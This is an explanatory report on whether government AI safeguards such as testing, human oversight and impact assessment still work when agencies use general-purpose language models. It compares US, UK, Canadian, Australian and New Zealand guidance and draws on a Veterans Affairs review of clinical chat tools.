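# Do government AI safeguards such as testing, human oversight and impact assessment work for general-purpose language models?

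## Why does it matter that a language model has no single use?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, answer enquiries, draft documents and flag suspicious claims. Many have issued guidance to their own agencies on how to use it safely. A safeguard is any measure that official guidance recommends or requires to reduce the risks of using AI. The guidance varies in legal force and detail, but the same few safeguards recur. An agency should test a system before putting it to real use (pre-deployment testing), keep a person able to check, correct or stop what it does (human oversight), and record beforehand whom it may affect and how, then keep that record up to date (impact assessment).

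Most of these safeguards were developed for software that did one known job. Agencies now also use general-purpose language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can do many different tasks. People choose the task by writing instructions, without retraining the model. Much of the literature prefers the terms "foundation models" or "general-purpose AI", which also cover image and sound models. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made general-purpose language models familiar. Government use of AI of all kinds has grown quickly. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and about half of the 2025 total were in operation or on trial. That count includes everything from predictive statistics to chatbots and doesn't separate out language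 models.

### How a model gets its task

Developers build a language model by training it to predict missing or upcoming words across an enormous body of text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this training does not tie the model to a particular job. The model acquires an internal representation of language that is also useful for translating, summarising, classifying and many other tasks it was not specifically trained for. Further training can make the model better at some tasks or at following instructions, but it can still be used for a wide range of tasks.

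Users give a language model its task as text, in the same input as the material to work on. An official can paste in a letter and ask for a three-sentence summary, or for reasons to think its writer is lying. Both requests go through the same text box to the same model, with no separate setting for summarising or detecting lies.

In most products, instructions come from two places. A user prompt is what a person types for one request. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the supplier or the agency, that accompanies every request and is usually hidden from the user. It might tell the model to summarise housing case notes, use plain English and decline anything else. Developers train models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with a user prompt. But both are text, and the model has only learned to put one ahead of the other, so it may not always do so.

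Changing the model's instructions can also change how well it works. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that capabilities can shift significantly with prompting, further training and access to tools, and can decline in unfamiliar contexts. A model that writes good summaries may therefore not be good at detecting fraud.

Agencies use these models in two kinds of product. A general-purpose assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, is a chat product for staff that is not tied to a single task. A purpose-built tool does one task, though it may run on the same kind of model. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) warn against being too reassured by purpose-built tools, because the model's dispositions carry over into any product a supplier builds on it, and tailored packaging can make a general model look like a narrow one.

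### One input, one output, one decision

Unlike a language model, a conventional fraud score has one use. It returns a number that is used to decide whether to refer a benefit claim to an investigator. It takes a fixed set of fields from the claim, so it can't process a witness statement.

Real systems of this kind are common and can be very simple. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, give the example of the Care Assessment Needs score at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It is a set of logistic regressions (a standard statistical method for turning known characteristics into a probability) that sort veterans in the department's health system by risk. US federal rules still count it as AI.

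Relins and Birks, who write about British policing, argue that the narrowness of such tools did much of the safety work. They take four concerns that run through the official frameworks:

- Accuracy. Developers needed past cases with known outcomes to build the tool at all, and by holding some of those cases back they could count its errors.
- Bias. Once there is an error rate, an auditor can split it by ethnicity, sex or age and look for gaps.
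- Explainability. With a fixed list of inputs, an analyst can vary one at a time and see which of them moved the score.
- Accountability. The tool contributes a number and a named official acts on it, so it is fairly clear where the machine's part ends.

Evaluators of single-purpose tools could also build on earlier findings. A finding about facial recognition in one police force was useful for assessing it in another, because the task was the same. The tools were also slow and expensive to build, so there were few enough of them that auditors and regulators had some hope of keeping up.

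None of this made the tools safe. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, but they argue that people could find out what was wrong with it. With a general-purpose model, trying a new application takes only a prompt. The same model that drafts an email will attempt to triage a child-protection referral, and nobody has to define success, collect cases or raise a budget first. Safety work that used to be part of building the tool therefore becomes optional.

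The paper argues from the existing literature and reports no experiment of its own. It makes a good case that the old assurances lapse by default. It also claims that no adequate replacement has yet emerged, which is a much stronger claim and depends on how each safeguard performs in practice.

### The use case as the unit of approval

Guidance for public bodies mostly provides for approving uses of AI, usually called use cases. A use case is a described task, with its users, its data and the people it affects. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US federal agencies, defines the term more broadly. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. OMB's *2024 Guidance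 for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), from the previous administration, uses the same wording. Agencies fill in a form for each use case, with fields for the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits and the outputs.

There were sound reasons to base the rules on how AI is used. Harm depends heavily on what people do with an output, and much less on the technique behind it. Friedler and Selbst trace the US rules to a decade of work by civil rights groups, journalists and researchers on what data-driven systems were doing to people in areas such as credit, housing and criminal justice. The resulting policy starts from effects on people. It also had to be specific enough for an agency to act on and general enough to cover both detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' suicide risk, to use their examples. A rule of the form "if the use affects people in these ways, take these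 steps" fits both cases, while no single test or threshold would.

If anything, language models strengthen that reasoning. Wang and colleagues observe that older decision tools raised much the same worries about fairness and due process whether they scored job applicants or tenants. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use has its own hazards. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are poor predictors of harm.

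Language models are less closely tied to the job they were approved for than earlier systems were. A fraud-scoring system could do little besides score fraud, but a user can switch a language model from its approved job to another by typing a different instruction.

### How a use changes after approval

In an invented example, a council approves a general-purpose assistant to summarise case notes. The council tests a sample of summaries, tells staff to check each summary against the notes, and records how errors might affect the people described in them. Some weeks later, an official asks the same assistant which benefit claimants the council should investigate for fraud. The assistant returns a list of names, with reasons.

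The official changed only the prompt, but that gave the model a task other than the one the council assessed. This kind of change is called redirection, and it happened without the council buying or installing anything new.

The two tasks differ greatly in how they can affect people. US federal policy, which would not bind a council, illustrates the difference. OMB lets agencies list the summarising of lengthy reports as one entry for many offices, unless a particular use is high-impact. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) presumes that detecting the fraudulent use of government services is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's action.

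New user prompts are the quickest way for a use to drift from what the agency approved. They are also the most scattered, because any member of staff with access can write one at any time. The agency can also change the use by editing the system prompt, though only a few identifiable people handle such edits. If the council's IT team added a line asking the assistant to point out inconsistencies in claimants' accounts, every summary would suggest some suspicion of the claimant, even for staff who never asked for it.

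The supplier can also replace the model. The council's description of the use would still be accurate, because the staff, notes and instructions haven't changed. But the test results are for the old model, and the new one may leave out different things. An agency would miss this change if it watched only for new tasks, and it would miss the official's fraud question if it watched only for software updates.

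*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats these models as infrastructure used across many settings, which makes it harder both to oversee them and to decide who is responsible for a result. In the council's case, those who might be responsible include the supplier, the team that approved a summarising tool, and the official who typed a one-line prompt.

### What it means for a safeguard to transfer

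A safeguard transfers to general-purpose language models if it still reduces risk for uses that nobody had specified when the agency applied it. The council's case can illustrate each of the three possible conclusions about a safeguard.

- The safeguard transfers as it is. A technical limit on which files the assistant can open works the same way whatever the official types.
- It transfers only if the agency repeats it for each use. The council may know how often summaries omit an important fact. That figure is no error rate for fraud accusations, but a second test, on fraud cases, could supply one.
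- It does not transfer, and doing it again would add little. Staff can compare a summary with the notes it came from. When the list of suspects appears, there is no document to compare it with.

The middle verdict matters most, because a good reply to the whole worry depends on it. The reply is that safeguards apply to uses, not models, so a new use triggers them again. The fraud question is a different use from summarising, so the council should stop, test the assistant on fraud cases, assess what a false accusation does to a claimant, and make a new decision. On this view, it never mattered that the model has no single use, because nobody approved the model itself.

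Wang and colleagues agree with much of this. They describe how general-purpose models break the assumptions behind older regulation, but their first recommendation is still to regulate use cases and impacts rather than the technical features of AI systems. On paper, the US rules also cover systems that are redirected to a new purpose. OMB counts a change of purpose, like an update to the system, as a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and it lists "inappropriately repurposed" AI as a source of risk.

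The reply holds only if somebody notices the new use. A second use of a fraud score was easy to notice because it meant a second project, with a budget, a dataset and probably a contract, any of which would bring it to an approver's attention. The official's question to the assistant produces none of these. The official may not even see it as a new use, because the council approved the tool and the question is about the same files.

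The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, based its 2023 evidence review, *Foundation models in the public sector*, on published material, expert roundtables and a commissioned survey of UK law and guidance. Participants thought risk depended heavily on context. An automatically written email to a patient, for example, carries different risks from one to a colleague. They wanted risk assessed case by case, with existing impact assessments as the baseline. The review added that the public finds it harder to judge the likely effects of models that "lack a clear context of use".

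At that point, participants knew of demonstrations and prototypes, but no live system available to large numbers of civil servants or the public. Yet local authority leaders reported that many of their staff were already using ChatGPT and similar tools informally, and one was surprised to learn this at a staff away day. David Eaves of University College London compared this informal use to that of Dropbox, which staff had started using for work without their IT departments formally introducing or monitoring it.

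## Which safeguards do governments recommend, and what does each assume?

The United States, Canada and Australia have binding rules for their national agencies' own use of AI. The United Kingdom and New Zealand rely mainly on advice, which supplements general law on matters such as data protection and equality. The five countries differ most in who has to take precautions and for which uses, so one country might require a signed assessment for a tool while another only recommends a self-assessment.

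### The seven US practices

The main US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. It covers AI that executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, develop, buy or use. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its minimum practices. M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised other agencies how to apply it to hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

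Agencies must follow seven minimum practices, but only for high-impact AI:

1. Pre-deployment testing. The agency tests the system against the outcomes it expects in the real world and plans how to reduce the risks. If it has no access to the supplier's code, model or data, it can send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results.
2. Impact assessment. Before deployment, the agency documents the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also sets a schedule for reassessment. A colleague who took no part in developing the system reviews the document, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
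3. Monitoring. The agency keeps testing the system and has people review it periodically. They look for harmful effects, and for changes in the system, its data or the context of use.
4. Training. Operators learn to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks, and the agency repeats the training periodically.
5. Human oversight. The agency provides oversight, intervention and accountability to suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act before a person could approve the action.
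6. Appeals. People affected by an AI-enabled decision can get a timely human review and appeal against any negative effect, "when appropriate". An agency may adapt an appeals process it already has.
7. Public feedback. End users and the public can comment on the use case, where appropriate, and the agency takes the comments into account. OMB suggests usability tests, public hearings and customer surveys, among other methods.

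Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. The duties apply to each use separately, though OMB asks agencies to streamline approvals where several intended uses have closely related settings and substantially similar risks.

An agency can also run a pilot without meeting the minimum practices, though it must still apply them "where practicable". The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB gives no figure for either. The agency's chief AI officer, a senior official who coordinates its use of AI, must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency must track the certification centrally. Where possible, people who may interact with the system must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

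For systems in full use, the chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific application. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall or would unacceptably hold up essential agency work. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must recertify the waiver every year and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary as far as law and policy allow.

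M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under the Biden administration in March 2024. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. M-25-21 has a single high-impact category, which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes as simpler and narrower in focus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* lists risk assessments, transparency, safeguards for high-impact systems and a waiver process among the requirements of M-24-10, and all of these have counterparts in M-25-21. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the revision kept the core governance requirements "on paper", but doubted that the administration's Department of Government Efficiency would follow them.

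The seven practices leave out two protections for individuals that were in M-24-10. That memo told agencies to notify people whom a rights-impacting system had negatively affected, and to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. OMB now mentions opting out only in connection with pilots.

Another memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers agencies' purchases of language models. By March 2026, agencies had to add contract terms on the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" to their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate those principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

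### Advice in the UK and New Zealand

The UK government has published three overlapping sets of guidance for public bodies. All three are advisory but often use "must", sometimes for a legal duty, such as the duty to consider equality, and sometimes for strong advice. Readers therefore cannot tell from the wording alone which steps are compulsory.

The broadest of them is the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which the UK Government (2025) published as an expanded version of its earlier framework for generative AI. It has ten principles for teams that build, buy or use AI. Teams should test a product fully before deployment, check it regularly once it is live, and have people validate any high-risk decision influenced by AI. Nobody can review each chatbot reply before it goes out, so for chatbots the government asks teams to exercise human control at other stages. The Playbook also advises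 against fully automating significant decisions, and against using AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* scheduled an April 2026 update to the section on buying AI, but in August the published Playbook still showed no revision since its publication in February 2025.

The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), updated in December 2025, covers data projects as well as AI projects. It goes further than the Playbook in tying AI projects to existing legal duties. A team must complete a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The team must also assess a project's effects on equality before deciding to start it, while it runs and after it ends.

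For oversight, the Framework recommends that teams record how much of a process is automatic and name the people responsible for supervising it. For tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which it names, teams should identify who is responsible for the outputs and take on that responsibility themselves if it is unclear. The Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) announced plans for another version of the Framework in the first half of 2026. In June, the technology minister Ian Murray still described the Framework as detailed guidance with a self-assessment, in a written answer to a parliamentary question (*Ministers*, 2026).

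The newest document, the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (8 September 2026), gives teams a method for working out what could go wrong and a workbook for recording the answers. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose a team puts the chance that a chatbot will give harmful advice at 30%, which counts as a likelihood of 3, and rates the impact at 4. The risk scores 12 out of 25. The team then compares the risk with the level its organisation is willing to tolerate, and decides whether to avoid it, limit it, pass it to a third party or accept it.

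The government tells teams to repeat the exercise throughout a system's life, because AI systems change and there is "no 'final version' to validate against". Its reasons for repeating it include model updates, new data and changes in how people use the system. Scoring is also difficult. The government acknowledges that AI projects have little historical data for estimating likelihoods, and suggests combining that data with expert judgement and trials.

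New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework, from early 2025, is less prescriptive. It sets out principles drawn from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and leaves agencies to decide how to apply them. Separate guidance covers generative AI. Agencies that signed the 2020 Algorithm Charter also promised to explain the role of people in decisions informed by algorithms and to give the public a way to challenge those decisions.

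### Duties that grow with risk in Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019, before the boom in language models. It binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the 2023 version as requiring impact assessments, bias testing, data governance, peer review and a means of recourse. The government amended the Directive again on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and made systems and their effects more transparent.

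A Canadian department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the project at one of four impact levels. The level determines many of the department's other duties. Projects at levels 2 to 4 must go through peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the complete review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production.

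Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a system's impact level can change only when the department completes a new assessment with updated information about the project. Taking the required precautions does not lower the level, so a high-impact system keeps its high-impact duties even if its owners think they have dealt with the risks.

Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect in December 2025, combines mandatory requirements with recommended actions. The government says many of the requirements "apply at the use case level". Its *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check every new use case against a set of criteria during the design phase and to document the result. Agencies have twelve months from the policy's start to begin these checks, so some may not start until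 late 2026.

An agency must complete a full impact assessment before deploying any use case that meets one or more of the criteria. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, lists fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, security and human-centred values as the matters to consider (DTA, 2026). In its *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025), the Australian Government tells teams to measure each use against the country's AI Ethics Principles. Those principles include reliability, accountability and the ability to contest an outcome, so the Australian assessment covers several safeguards that OMB lists separately.

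According to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian computing, a designated board or senior executive must govern high-risk uses after the assessment and review them every year. The agency must also report the remaining risks to the DTA. For medium-risk uses, the policy only encourages stronger governance. All government staff must complete training in responsible AI within twelve months. Early experiments are exempt if they create no security or privacy risks, a looser test than the certification a US pilot needs. APS Academy, the public service's training body, still listed version 2.0 of the policy in July 2026. Its summary of the requirements also includes safety reporting and incident management.

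### How the documents compare

In the table, "required" means a binding rule applies to the uses the document covers, which for the United States are only high-impact uses. Canadian duties vary with the impact level. New Zealand's framework is not in the table because it states principles and leaves agencies to decide the steps.

| Document | Testing | Impact assessment | Monitoring | Training | Human oversight | Appeals | Public feedback |
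|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: OMB, M-25-21 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required, when appropriate | Required, where appropriate |
| UK Government, AI Playbook | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| UK Government, Data and AI Ethics Framework | Recommended | Required by other laws in some cases | Recommended | Expertise recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
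| UK Government, AI Risk Management Toolkit | Recommended | Recommended, as risk scoring | Recommended | Raised in questions for teams | Accountability treated as a risk | Treated as a risk | User research recommended |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, Directive | Required | Required | Required | Required, by level | Required, by level | Required | Expert peer review from level 2 |
| Australian Government, AI policy | Through the impact assessment | Required for in-scope uses | Yearly review of high-risk uses | Required for all staff | Through the impact assessment | Through the impact assessment | No separate duty |

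The seven US practices look the strictest in the table, but they apply only to federal uses classed as high-impact. The UK guidance requires much less but covers almost any public-sector AI project.

### What each safeguard assumes about the use

All of these safeguards depend on knowing something beforehand about how the system will be used. The documents seldom state this assumption, but their wording usually implies it.

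Testing assumes that the test cases resemble what people will later ask the system to do. OMB wants tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes", which requires someone to predict those outcomes. It also recommends that agencies check whether a supplier has trained its model on the test data, because such a model may score well and then do worse in real use. The UK Government's Playbook follows an international quality standard in defining validation as evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application".

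The Playbook gives the example of GOV.UK Chat, a pilot chatbot that answers questions using information from the government's website. The Government Digital Service had experts rate answers to typical questions without telling them whether the model or a person had written each one. It later invited 1,000 website users to try the tool and had the experts rate those answers too. The team had chosen to focus on business users, and the tool reached 80% accuracy on the kind of question they asked.

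An impact assessment assumes that the agency can identify who will be affected, and how, before the system is in use. The first item in OMB's required assessment is "the intended purpose for the AI and its expected benefit", and the agency must also show that its data suit that purpose. The EU's AI Act also relies on a system's "intended purpose" when it sorts systems by risk. In its Ethics Framework, the UK Government asks teams to understand "which individuals or groups could potentially benefit or be treated unfairly", and suggests recording why a project collects data so that the project "does not grow beyond its defined scope". Australian agencies make their initial check while still working out what the system has to do.

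For human oversight to work, the reviewer has to know the task well enough to recognise a bad answer. The Ethics Framework calls for someone to verify the outputs of language-model tools for "incorrect information and potential biases", which takes knowledge of both the subject and the tool. Murray cited more specific guidance on using AI to draft advice for ministers. Officials must read the draft to make sure it is accurate and relevant to "their policy work", and check the sources. This assumes that they are using AI in a field they already know. OPM's hiring memo, as reported by FedScoop, is more demanding. The official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and only then adopts the work, which assumes there are data to review and some reasoning to evaluate.

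Under OMB's rules, training should be specific to the system and to "how it is being used", so the trainer has to know in advance what the system will be used for. Australia's compulsory training covers responsible AI in general and goes to all staff, so it doesn't require that knowledge.

Monitoring needs a known measure of success, or at least a settled idea of normal performance. The UK Government's Playbook describes monitoring as a way to ensure that a system is "operating as expected" and to have evidence that it is. What counts as success depends on the task. In the Ethics Framework, a team whose system flags fraudulent claims might compare error rates between groups, while one handling research grants might check whether different groups get proportional access to the money.

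The measures in the Risk Management Toolkit follow the same logic. For a system that sorts cases into categories, the UK Government suggests accuracy, precision and recall. If the system flags fraud, precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent claims that it flags. For a language model, the Toolkit's example is BERTScore, which rates how close a generated text is in meaning to a reference text, so somebody has to supply an example of a good answer. Canadian departments could look for their standard in the law behind a service. In the 2021 text of the Directive, the Government of Canada told them to monitor outcomes and verify compliance with "institutional and program legislation".

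Appeals work only if there is an identifiable decision and the person affected knows there is something to challenge. OMB promises human review to people "affected by AI-enabled decisions". In the Playbook, the UK Government adds that people must know that the service they are using includes an AI system and what that system does, since otherwise they could hardly contest what it did. The government also warns that appeals are not enough on their own, because some people may not realise they have been harmed.

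Public feedback also requires a described use, because OMB asks agencies to invite comments "on the use case".

All of these governments allow for changes in how AI is used. OMB expects monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the context of use, and Australia reviews its high-risk uses every year. In its advice on user research, the UK Government tells teams that people may use an AI product in ways its designers did not intend. It suggests that researchers find out what these uses are and why people adopted them, because they may reveal new opportunities as well as risks.

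## When does a general-purpose assistant trigger the safeguards at all?

The seven US practices bind an agency only after one of its officials has decided that a use of AI is high-impact. Canada uses a questionnaire, and Australia a set of criteria, to decide whether their stricter duties apply. An official classifying a fraud score can see what it is for, but one classifying a general-purpose assistant has to do so before users have chosen most of its tasks. If the agency treats the assistant as one use, deciding that it isn't high-impact exempts all of those tasks from the required safeguards.

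### What counts as "a principal basis"

OMB defines AI as high-impact when it serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas. These include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit or jobs; access to critical government services; and human health and safety.

OMB does not define "principal basis", but it says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". It also says AI can be part of the process behind a high-impact decision and fall outside the definition if its output was not a principal basis for the result.

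Suppose a doctor reads an assistant's summary of a patient's history, examines the patient and changes a prescription. Whether the summary was a principal basis for that decision depends on how much the doctor relied on it. The official who classified the assistant months earlier could not have known how much that would be, and it may be different for the next patient.

The wording of the definition also varies between documents. M-25-21's phrase "a principal basis" allows for several. But OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) restates it in a footnote as "the primary basis", and the Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats that wording for the department's own buyers. Only one basis can be primary, and a doctor could nearly always claim it was their own judgement. Both documents cite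 M-25-21 as the source of the definition, so the broader wording should prevail, but a buyer who reads only the purchasing rules will apply a narrower test.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. In healthcare, they include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. Others cover benefit claims, federal hiring, immigration risk assessments, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. OMB can ask to see the explanation, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

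The presumption gives agencies limited help because the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. An agency must first decide whether its AI meets that description, which is the hardest question. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which the current rules replaced, also had "principal basis" in its definitions, but its presumptions applied wherever an agency expected AI to "control or significantly influence" an outcome. A summary that swayed a doctor without deciding the treatment could have met the 2024 test for the presumption but failed the 2025 one.

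In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the current definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output was a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Officials would find that test clearer, but it would also cover every AI summary that anyone reads while handling a case, so agencies would need lighter duties for minor uses.

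According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), most agencies adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but their procedures for applying it varied in complexity. The Department of Energy set up a working group, which wrote a checklist. The Department of Transportation has a committee that advises on safety, rights and security. Some smaller agencies described how they would assess a high-impact use but reported having none.

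### Is an assistant inside office software exempt?

Copilot may also fall outside the safeguards because Microsoft sells it as part of its office software. M-25-21 takes its definition of "AI system" from a 2022 law, which excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The law's examples are a word processor and a map navigation system. An agency could read this as exempting an assistant that opens in a panel beside a document.

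The text of M-25-21 gives that reading little support. OMB applies the memorandum to "AI" and defines high-impact AI as "AI with an output" of the relevant kind. It defines "AI" separately, with no exception for commercial products. OMB uses the narrower term "AI system" in a few of the detailed duties, such as training operators and reassessing a system after changes, but not in the high-impact test or the memorandum's statement of scope. OMB also applies the rules to the AI functions of a larger information system instead of the whole system, and an assistant inside office software fits that description fairly well.

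The instructions for the annual inventory also indicate that an assistant in office software is probably not exempt. OMB includes "AI-assisted tools in word processors" among the uses that agencies must report, and tells them to list any high-impact use individually. That instruction would make little sense if AI in a word processor could never be high-impact. But OMB doesn't say this explicitly in M-25-21, and an agency could still argue that the few duties worded around an "AI system" do not apply.

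The exclusion matters more when an agency is buying, because M-25-22 covers "AI systems or services". OMB tells agencies to ask two questions before they treat a product as excluded:

- Is it widely available to the public, or has the supplier specialised or customised it for agencies?
- Does it have substantial purposes other than AI, or is AI a main purpose?

The safeguards would likely exclude a word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling, but cover one that people use mainly for its AI. By that reasoning, they cover a chat assistant even though anyone can buy it, because it has little use apart from its AI. An assistant panel in a word processor is harder to classify because the answer depends on why the agency is paying for the software.

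M-25-22 also comes closer than M-25-21 to treating a general-purpose product as having many uses. Before buying, agencies must identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases" and make an initial judgement of whether the system is "likely to host high-impact AI use cases". They should also tell bidders if a high-impact use is reasonably likely during the contract. A hospital system buying a chat assistant for its clinicians would almost certainly foresee that some would use it for clinical notes.

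Officials are also under pressure to move quickly. The Department of the Interior repeats the duty to consider foreseeable uses, but it also asks its buyers to look at ways to reward "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up work, such as recognition and bonuses. The memorandum contains no similar suggestion for officials who spot a high-impact use and slow a purchase down.

### Two routes to a clinical note at Veterans Affairs

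The best evidence of what classification does in practice comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare to US military veterans. Its independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), began reviewing the use of AI chat tools in clinical work in October 2025. It interviewed health and technology leaders and examined policies, messages and meeting minutes. Its concerns were serious enough that it issued an early warning in January, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

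VA had authorised two general-purpose assistants for work with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician could paste in a visit transcript, ask for a note, and copy the result into the patient's health record. Neither assistant could search the web during the review, so their information was out of date. VA later reported that it had turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

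The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a purpose-built tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA had classified it as affecting both rights and safety under the 2024 rules, and as high-impact in 2025. VA applied OMB's minimum practices to the tool, although M-25-21 allows agencies to run limited pilots without following all of them.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
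|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Clinical documentation | General use |
| Material | The conversation during a visit | Whatever the user supplies, with a prompt |
| Clinical output | A draft note | A draft note, a summary or something else, depending on the prompt |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| OMB's seven practices | Applied | Not applied |

VA offered staff general training, presentations and tip sheets to help them use the assistants, and hosted online forums where they could swap prompts. But nobody centrally selected the prompts or evaluated the outputs that clinicians might rely on. One AI leader acknowledged that the two assistants "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

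This is close to a matched comparison, because the department, the rules and much of the work were the same, but only the Scribe had the safeguards. VA classed the Scribe as high-impact, so it had evidently accepted that a draft note can meet the "principal basis" test. The chat tools could produce the same kind of note, so VA seems to have treated them differently because of what each product was designed for. OMB tells agencies to evaluate the "specific output" when they classify a use, and VA would have had to look at users' prompts to do that.

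Summaries may show the same split. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found that VA's high-impact uses included one called "Summarization of Clinical Data". Staff were also sharing prompts for using the chat tools to summarise patient care.

The VA OIG did not measure errors in notes from either route. The case therefore shows that a label determined which safeguards people got, but not that patients were safer when their clinicians used the Scribe. The review cites a published study of errors in AI-written clinical notes, but that study did not test VA's tools.

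#### What the shared prompts can show

Most of the inspectors' evidence of clinical use came from an app that two staff members had built for sharing prompts. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors judged 79 (59%) to be clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

The 59% is a share of uploaded prompts, so it doesn't show how much of VA's chatbot use is clinical. People chose to upload their prompts, and those who did were probably keener on the tools than their colleagues. They also had more reason to share a long template for a clinical note than a request like "make this email shorter". The count gives a prompt that one person tried once the same weight as a prompt that hundreds of clinicians use daily. The inspectors had no better figure because VA could not measure how widely staff used the assistants for clinical work.

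The larger forum, for feedback on VA GPT, had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which shows wide interest in the assistants but doesn't show what people did with them. The sample still supports the more modest conclusion that clinicians were using general-purpose assistants for clinical notes, in a place where the department's AI leaders could see it, and that the classification had not changed.

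#### The leaders' case and the inspector's answer

VA's leaders justified treating the chat assistants differently by comparing them to search engines and stressing each user's responsibility. On that view, a hospital doesn't carry out an impact assessment before a doctor looks something up, and the doctor is responsible for what happens next.

The inspectors called the search-engine analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as an entry in a medical record. The next doctor who opens that record may not know that a model wrote the entry. User responsibility is a better argument than the analogy, but users of the Scribe must also answer for their notes, so it can't explain why VA treated the tools differently.

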